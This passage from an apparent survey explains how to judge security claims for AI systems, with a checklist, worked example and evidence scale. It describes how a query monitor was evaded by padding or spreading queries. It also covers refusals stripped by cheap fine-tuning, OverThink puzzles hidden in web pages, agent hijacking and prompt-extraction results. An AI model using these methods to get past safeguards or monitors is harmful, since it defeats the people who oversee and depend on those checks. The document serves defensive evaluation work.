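These results remove most of the evidence that outsiders can tell which documents a model was trained on, but they do not show that it is impossible. The attacks worked better on models that had gone through their training data several times, and slightly better on larger models, but Duan and colleagues tested none above 12 billion parameters. An average near 50% may also hide a few records that are easy to identify as training data. The services that output whole books for Ahmed and colleagues had clearly retained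 those books. Zhou and colleagues think data that customers use for further training is at greater risk, because there is less of it and it is repeated more.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that these attacks cannot prove what a model was trained on when its training data is secret. Suppose a newspaper uses an attack to argue that a company trained on one of its articles. A court would want to know the attack's false positive rate. Measuring it requires articles that could equally well have been in the training data but were not, and nobody outside the company can collect them. This objection applies to future attacks as well as present ones, but not to an auditor who plants canaries in the training data, because the auditor chooses at random which canaries to plant and which to hold back.

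### How much access to give the attacker

Athalye and colleagues, who broke image defences from 2018, assumed an attacker who could see the whole model and query it without limit. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that this threat model has become the default for judging defences, although few real attackers have such access. The threat model also assumes a defender who never reacts, whereas the operator of a real service can log queries, limit them and close accounts.

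Eykholt and colleagues describe a published attack in which a hospital employee looks at a patient's record without permission and hides this from a model that searches the access logs for unusual behaviour. The attacker needs a copy of the model and much of the log. The researchers calculate that even the weaker version of the attack requires about 24,700 of a week's 82,500 entries. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Anyone who could get the rest would probably work in the IT department and have easier ways to avoid the model.

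The study also tested a simple monitor. An attack that sees only a classifier's outputs usually sends many images, each slightly different from the last. The monitor kept fingerprints of the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new query nearly matched one of them. The attacker lost if an alarm went off before the classifier made a mistake. The attack beat an adversarially trained classifier in all 100 trials without the monitor, after 72 queries on average, and in 13 trials with it.

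An attacker who suspects a monitor can send random ordinary pictures between the real queries. With 35 rounds of these after each real query, the attacker succeeded in 23 of 100 trials, and with longer gaps in almost all of them. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the extra queries take time and money, and that an attacker who underestimates the gap needed will be detected.

The experiment had a single user. An attacker with many accounts could spread the queries among them, and a monitor that compares queries across all customers might raise many false alarms. An attacker can also avoid the monitor by developing the attack on another model and sending only the finished input. This mostly failed on the cars, but the pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues designed against one web agent usually worked on others too.

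The critics' own examples also support testing with unlimited queries. In all four documented cases they review of people evading real systems, the attacker could query the model, or a copy of it, without limit. For instance, an email security company put its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned, which let researchers collect enough data to train a copy. Eykholt and colleagues blame the operators for not monitoring their systems, but a test with unlimited queries is realistic for an unmonitored system.

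Tests with and without monitoring support different claims. A filter that fails when an attacker can make unlimited queries may still be adequate when combined with a good monitor. The seller's claim is then about the filter and monitor together, so the evidence has to come from attacks on the two together.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Software around the model can also make a system less secure in ways that tests of the model alone would not detect. A duplicate filter can invalidate a proven privacy guarantee, and a shared cache can reveal to one customer what another has asked.

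Testers can miss attacks on a resource they do not measure. Customers usually pay for every token a model generates, including the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called OverThink, in which someone hides puzzles in a web page that a reasoning model will read. The model works through the puzzles and gives the same answer it would have given without them, but takes up to 46 times as long. A tester who checks only the answers would see nothing wrong. None of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed is designed to stop attacks that increase a customer's bill.

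Operators also change systems after testing them. Many providers let customers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with forbidden requests, with ten harmful examples and for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened the model's refusals, so a company can cause this unintentionally. A provider's jailbreak tests on the original model are therefore poor evidence of how a customer's fine-tuned version will behave.

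Sometimes the tested version is stricter than the deployed one, as with the prototype of Anthropic's filters that the bounty participants attacked.

### Defences that nobody tried on a live service

Zhou and colleagues found that 45 (64%) of the 70 studies that present attacks or measurements included tests on a production service, compared with 15 (30%) of the 50 that present defences.

Lack of access explains much of this gap. An attacker needs only a paid account, but researchers need the provider's cooperation to test a defence inside the model or its serving software. In Zhou and colleagues' tables, customers can install 20 of the 50 defences themselves, and researchers had tried 12 of those on a production service. Only a provider can install the other 30, and researchers had tried three of those in production. For most defences that depend on the provider, the public evidence comes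 from models that the researchers ran themselves.

Few designers test their defences against a determined attacker. Of 20 defences meant to keep a model following its provider's rules or its user's instructions, five had a full adaptive evaluation, seven had a partial one and eight had none.

Several features of the review limit these numbers.

- For attacks and defences concerning model behaviour, Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies, such as those from leading conferences or in wide use. The 20 defences are therefore not a random sample. Less prominent work is probably tested less thoroughly, so the true share with a full adaptive evaluation may be below 25%.
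- Even a random sample of 20 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 9% to 49%.
- One person classified all 120 studies, and a second classified 30 of them independently. They agreed least about adaptive evaluation, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
- Each study counts by its strongest test. A defence that its designers tried once on a commercial API counts the same as one that protects a real product.
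- The review found fewer studies from 2025 than from 2024, because it relied partly on citations and new work has few.

None of this is likely to erase the gap between 64% and 30%, but the exact percentages describe only this collection of studies.

A second review, *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern for *deep research agents*, which search the web, read dozens or hundreds of pages and write a report with citations. It classified 34 security studies of these agents and similar search tools. Nineteen used simulated or offline collections of pages, 11 used the real web, and four inserted test pages into real search results. None planted false information on the web and traced it into a commercial product's finished report. Six people worked on both reviews, so the two are not fully independent.

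Researchers have a good reason not to plant false information on the live web, since it could mislead real users. But testing on a simulated collection can make attacks look either easier or harder than they are. In a small collection, a planted page is easy to find, whereas on the real web it competes with millions of others. But an attacker on the real web can edit a page that already ranks well. In one of the studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, changing about 13 words on a single popular page with user comments got that page cited in 38% to 51% of reports. An agent's many rounds of searching can dilute one false page among true ones, or make things worse if the page influences later searches. Luo and colleagues' own experiment, with 3,520 research runs, also took place offline.

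### What stays unpublished

Both reviews cover only what researchers published. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the published record favours attacks. Of the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security, Zhang classified 644 as about attacks and 518 as about defences. The imbalance was larger at security conferences (189 to 90) than at AI conferences (332 to 297).

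The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. With duplicates left in, it is 1.4. Leaving out one review of certified defences raises it to 1.9, and leaving out one review of black-box attacks lowers it to 1.1. The counts also can't establish publication bias, because they don't show how much work of either kind went unpublished.

An attack paper needs one success against one version of one system, often under favourable conditions. A defence paper has to convince reviewers that its method will hold against attacks nobody has tried yet. Companies have little reason to describe protections that work, because a description could help attackers and competitors. The public record can therefore contain many broken defences while effective ones are in use but unreported.

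Selection probably affects attack papers too, because a group that succeeds in attacking one car can publish the result, while a group that fails may drop the project. The earlier sign studies that included a commercial car each tested one model, once per attack. Wang and colleagues published the 28 failures because they set out to measure both success and failure.

A lack of published evidence is weak evidence that a deployed system is secure or that it is insecure. If nobody has described how a provider separates its customers' data, the provider may have an excellent method or none. If nobody has published an attack on a product, the product may be secure, nobody may have tried to attack it, or someone may have succeeded and not reported it.

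Zhang accepts that, in places, industry may already have useful defences and the harder task may be getting them into more systems. But he argues that defences that exist only as private practice give the field no shared understanding of what works. The problem is more immediate for customers, who have no grounds for relying on a protection, however good, if they cannot find out what it does, who has attacked it or whether it is still switched on. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the protection should still work after disclosure.

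A provider can give evidence of a deployed system's security without publishing everything about it. Anthropic, for example, kept the weights of its filters private but described their design, let outsiders attack them for money, and reported the successful jailbreaks.

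## How to assess a defence claim

Most defence claims reach customers as a sentence on a vendor's website, a percentage in a system card or the abstract of a paper, with far less evidence than Anthropic published about its filters. Eight questions, asked in order, help to assess such a claim. Researchers and government bodies have published guidance on most of these questions, but they disagree about how strong the test attacker should be and how much the defender should disclose.

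### 1. What exactly does the seller claim?

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first turn each policy into a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop them, and the developer specifies which attackers it means. Customers can do the same with a vendor's claim. They might restate "Our assistant is protected against prompt injection" as "nobody who emails the user can make the assistant send out data from the inbox". If the vendor won't agree to any such version, the customer has no specific claim to test.

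*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, argues that without a threat model a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, anyone can refute the claim that a classifier is "robust" if an attacker may replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, and nobody can refute it if the designers may dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic.

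A threat model also protects designers from unfair tests. Suppose they claim only that changes of up to 8 steps per colour value won't fool the classifier. Someone who fools it by rotating the picture has found something useful, but under the guide's rules they haven't broken the defence. A company whose users can upload rotated pictures should still look for a different product.

### 2. Against whom, with what access and budget?

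Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to testing and add that an attacker must not be able to work out the defender's secrets by querying the system. A defence that adds the same random numbers to every output fails this condition, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the numbers.

Nasr and colleagues put no practical limit on the attacker's computing power. Eykholt and colleagues object that, under this assumption, researchers ignore every defence outside the model. They found that all 31 defences against evasion in IBM's open-source testing library either filter the model's inputs or change the model itself.

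A third approach is to measure the attacker's effort. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes a hypothetical developer who hires people to attack an AI assistant's safeguards and estimates how much work it takes to get past them. The developer then uses the estimate to model how much the assistant would help real criminals. The aim is to connect test results to the decision about whether to release the assistant, which a success rate alone does not do.

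Readers should check that the evidence matches the claim. For example, an estimate of the resources an attacker needs does not show that nobody can bypass a filter.

### 3. Did the testers attack a prototype or the deployed system?

An attack tests only the parts of a system that the testers switched on. Deep and colleagues turned off Gemini's built-in safety filters to see what each of their defences did alone. That is a sensible way to compare defences, but the system they tested was not the one customers get. The filters made little difference in this case. Without any added defence, the chatbot had leaked everything by round 9 with the filters off and by round 10 with them on.

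A developer may also offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms or to different types of customer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, therefore recommends that developers assess their safeguards for each major configuration rather than once per model. According to the report, current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring.

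In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an abstraction error to judge a whole company from a test of one component. They also want auditors to look at internal use, because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in a test, not in a product.

### 4. Did the attackers know the defence?

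*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models, shows how much attack success rates can depend on whether the attacks were written for the model being tested. CAISI staff tested agents built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing injection attack succeeded 11% of the time. They then wrote new attacks for this model with colleagues from the UK institute, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

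The attacks were written using a random part of the user tasks and tested on the rest, so the 81% success rate is not a result of fitting the attacks to the test. They also worked in three other simulated environments they were not designed for.

A report of failed adaptive attacks should include evidence that the attacks were any good. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks.

- A bigger budget should make the attack succeed more often.
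- An attacker who may change the input without limit should always win.
- A new attack should break a defence that other researchers have already broken.

If an attack fails these checks, a programming error may be why it failed against the defence. The guide calls its full checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of its time, did not satisfy every item on it.

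Tramèr and colleagues began each of their 13 retests by reading the paper for reasons the defence might fail. A reader who can't run attacks can still do this. If the defence is a filter that looks for exact copies of a secret, for example, the reader can check whether the attackers tried to get the secret in another form.

Carlini and colleagues consider static tests of very limited use, while UK AISI lists tests on existing datasets among the kinds of evidence a developer might gather. Both views are defensible, because a static test can reveal a bad defence or show a provider that an update broke something, but passing one is weak evidence of security.

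### 5. What baseline shows that the protection did the work?

The simplest baseline is the same attack on the same system without the protection. Deep and colleagues attacked three unprotected chatbots, using each model as its own attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed their whole prompt within 10 rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. If a vendor had added a protective prompt to Claude and reported that it held for 200 rounds, readers without the baseline would credit the prompt with resistance the model already had. Claude may also have been a less effective attacker than the others, which a baseline would account for too.

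A second baseline is the best existing alternative. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, examined five methods that might protect an image classifier's training data but have no proof that they do. Designers of such defences usually say that theirs preserve more accuracy than DP-SGD. All five reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but none of the earlier evaluations had compared them with a DP-SGD model above 80%.

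Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, adding so little noise that its proven $\epsilon$ gave no meaningful guarantee. At similar accuracy, it resisted their attacks better than all five of the other defences they tested. They used only one image dataset, so the ranking may differ on other data. But almost any defence can look good when compared with a weak alternative.

### 6. What does it cost in usefulness and false refusals?

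A filter can stop every attack by blocking every input, so Carlini and colleagues also ask for accuracy on ordinary inputs. Where a defence can refuse an input, they ask for a curve showing how many harmless inputs it refuses at each level of strictness. GovAI asks for the false-positive rate on harmless prompts.

A filter with a low false-positive rate can still flag many harmless requests. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Each day it will flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If staff review the flagged requests, more than 99% of those they review will be harmless. If the filter refuses them instead, about 10,000 harmless requests a day will go unanswered.

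The costs also have to come from the same configuration as the security result, unlike the two headline figures for Anthropic's first filters.

### 7. Who ran the test?

Designers know their defence best, and Nasr and colleagues urge them to spend time trying to break it by hand. But designers also have the most reason to stop early. Carlini and colleagues warn that after months of work on a defence, it is easy to take a failed attack as proof that the defence works. The best evidence comes from a serious attempt by the designers to break the defence, followed by one from outsiders.

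Outside testers may not be independent, so a reader should ask who paid them, who chose the tests, and whether the company could have stopped publication. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships, preventing companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. Public contests spread the testing across more people. NIST describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models and found at least one successful attack on every model.

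The published guidance differs most on disclosure. Carlini and colleagues want designers to publish their code and trained models so that outsiders don't waste effort rebuilding the defences. The team that broke the 2018 image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication won't work for leading AI companies, since many relevant details are rightly confidential. They propose that auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

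Several of their co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from such a rule. The argument is still sound for a commercial filter whose weights would help attackers, but it is a poor excuse for an academic defence with no customers to protect.

### 8. Which version and date does the result cover?

Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They think each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. UK AISI asks developers for a plan to reassess their safeguards regularly, since new jailbreaks may appear even if the system stays the same.

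A test result is usable only if it comes with the model version, the safeguards in force and the date of the test. The test should be repeated when the system gets a new model, a new tool for an agent, further training on a customer's data or a new gateway.

### How much a run of failures proves

Many claims rest on a number of failed attacks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

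$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if 300 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 times has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest success rate still possible | Chance of success in 100 attempts at that rate |
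|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

If the true success rate is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with $k$ attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about $60k$ attempts, all of which fail. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is 6,000.

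Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge of about that size, in which people tried to make an email assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. He takes this as a sign that prompt injection has become much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where it could do irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable, because the arithmetic relies on two assumptions that rarely hold.

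The first assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose a tester sends 30 prompts ten times each, all 300 attempts fail, and the model nearly always treats a repeated prompt the same way. Those failures provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones, so a success rate of 10% is still possible. Attackers who learn from their failures also break the assumption, because their chances improve. In Deep and colleagues' tests, the prompt rules leaked in 0.4% of attacks over the first 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds.

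The second assumption is that future attackers will resemble the testers, since the bound applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made. If all 300 attempts were in English and the filter doesn't understand Welsh, the first attempt in Welsh may succeed. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. It would pass a test of a million random inputs 99.9% of the time, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may go straight to one that works.

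Extrapolating from a single-attempt success rate as if attempts were independent can also exaggerate the danger. When CAISI repeated attacks on five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but independent attempts would have brought it to practically 100%. As with Claude Opus 4.5, testers should therefore measure the success rate at the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

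All of these numbers also depend on who decides whether an attack succeeded, and testers often use another language model for this. Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be fooled in the same way as the models they judge, so they checked every attack marked as successful by hand. Attacks marked as failures need spot checks too, because a judge that misses successes makes a defence look better than it is.

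### Averages and the worst case

CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Attacks that ran a malicious program were highly damaging and often succeeded. Bulk data theft succeeded less often, but a single success could be disastrous. A customer can't see either fact from the 57% average, so they should ask for the rate on each goal and look first at the most damaging ones.

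For privacy, an average can hide a complete failure. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an invented defence that they call "name and shame". It publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. If a test covers a dataset $D$ of people inside and outside the training data, then for any attack

$$\text{share of members found} \le \text{share of false alarms} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

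With 50,000 people in the test, the attack does at most 0.002 percentage points better than guessing. The defence looks almost perfect, and looks better the more people the test includes, even though the named person has no privacy.

Real models behave similarly. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and measured how often an attack recognised each image as training data. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the attack recognised 4% of the images a model was trained on overall, but it was right 99.9% of the time for the most exposed image.

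The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. In a set of support messages, the most exposed might be the one from a customer with a rare illness. Training 20,000 models is impractical for most testers, but Aerni and colleagues got nearly the same answer with 64 models by adding 500 deliberately mislabelled images to the training data as canaries and measuring leakage only on those.

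When testers use several attacks, averaging the success rates can understate the risk. If one attack works only on requests 1 to 5 out of ten and another only on requests 6 to 10, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all ten. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a request as broken if any of the attacks breaks it.

### A worked example: "Embeddings are protected by noise"

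Suppose the company with the support messages is choosing a vector database, and a vendor advertises that "embeddings are protected by noise". When the company asks what this means, the vendor replies that it embeds each message with GTR and adds Gaussian noise with $\lambda = 0.01$ before storing the result, so a thief who copies the database can't read it.

This claim still can't be tested, because it doesn't define "reading" or limit the thief's effort. The company proposes a more precise version. A thief who has the stored embeddings, knows the embedding model and the noise level, and spends $1,000 on computing can recover the customer's surname from fewer than 1% of messages of up to 32 tokens. The noise must also reduce search quality on the company's own queries by no more than 5%.

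The 1% limit is a business decision. In a database of 200,000 messages that each contain a surname, a thief could recover up to 2,000 surnames under that limit. If that is too many, the company could require 0.1%, but the test would then need about 3,000 messages instead of 300.

To support the claim, the vendor would need to provide the following evidence.

1. An attack designed for noisy embeddings, for example one that first removes some of the noise, as in the published denoising attack. The attackers should also be able to run GTR without noise, as a real thief could.
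2. At least 300 test messages with surnames inserted at random, so that the attack can't guess them from the rest of the message.
3. Two controls. The same attack on embeddings without noise shows whether it works at all, and the same attack on shuffled embeddings shows how many surnames it gets by luck.
4. Search results with and without the noise.
5. Proof that the live database really adds the noise. The company can store a test message, download its embedding and subtract the one it gets from its own copy of GTR. At this noise level, the difference should have a length of about 0.28. If it is zero, the protection is off.

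The company should also ask whether the vendor ever adds fresh noise to the same message, such as when it rebuilds the database. A thief with 16 differently noised copies could average them and reduce the noise to a quarter of its strength.

The table shows what the company could conclude from some possible results.

| Result on 300 messages | What the company may conclude |
|---|---|
| The vendor has no test and only describes the noise | Nothing about surnames. The embeddings need the same protection as the messages |
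| Ordinary vec2text recovers no surnames | The noise stops a thief who runs a public attack without changing it |
| The adapted attack recovers none with noise and 5 without | Nothing, because the attack hardly works even on unprotected embeddings |
| The adapted attack recovers none with noise and 250 without | The claim holds for this attack, this noise level and messages like these |
| The adapted attack recovers 60 with noise and 250 without | The claim is false. The noise reduces recovery from 83% to 20%, which may still be useful as an extra layer |
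| The adapted attack recovers 3 with noise and 3 from shuffled embeddings | The 3 are probably lucky guesses, and the test needs rarer surnames |

Even if an attack succeeds on 0 of 300 messages, the 300 failures are not independent, because they all come from one trained attack and a better one might succeed on many of the same messages. A second team with its own attack would add more evidence than another 300 messages.

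Given the published denoising results, the vendor would probably fail the test on surnames. Until someone runs it, the company should restrict access to the embeddings as strictly as it would to the original messages.

### A scale for the evidence

Two of the guides propose scales for grading whole companies or deployments. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. They describe the first level as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that combine several kinds of test to judge whether a system is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. A simpler scale is enough for a single claim.

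| Level | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assertion, with no test | Nothing to check |
| 2 | Static test | Real attackers can change their methods |
| 3 | Adaptive test by the designers | The designers may stop too early |
| 4 | Independent adaptive test in a laboratory | The deployed system may differ |
| 5 | Independent adaptive test of the live system | Covers one version on one date |
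| 6 | Proof whose assumptions someone has checked against the running system | Covers only attacks that fit the proof's description |

The level measures the quality of the evidence, not whether the claim is true. If an independent team has broken a defence on a live service, that is level 5 evidence against it. A claim loses its level when the system changes, until someone repeats the test. A level 6 proof doesn't replace a level 5 test, because attackers may use a route that the proof doesn't cover.

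The six assumptions that operators commonly make fall at different points on the scale.

| Assumption | Best evidence so far | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings are unreadable | Level 4 | Inversion attacks by several teams, mostly on short texts |
| The API hides the weights | Level 5 for the last layer | Attacks on OpenAI models in 2024, with the hidden sizes confirmed by the company |
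| Training data stays inside the model | Level 5 for famous books, level 4 for most other text | Extraction from four live services, and membership inference on open models |
| Customers are isolated from one another | Level 5 for the providers tested | Two audits of prompt caches about a year apart |
| The model keeps instructions apart from data | Level 4 for published defences, level 5 for a few products | Adaptive retests, and disclosures such as the Copilot flaw |
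| Filters and refusals hold | Level 5 for a few leading models | Public challenges and government red-teaming |

None of the six has level 6 evidence in the form operators usually rely on. Differential privacy comes closest, but only for the few models trained with it. An agent built like CaMeL could reach level 6 for its actions, but only if someone checked the policies and the interpreter in the product the customer is buying.
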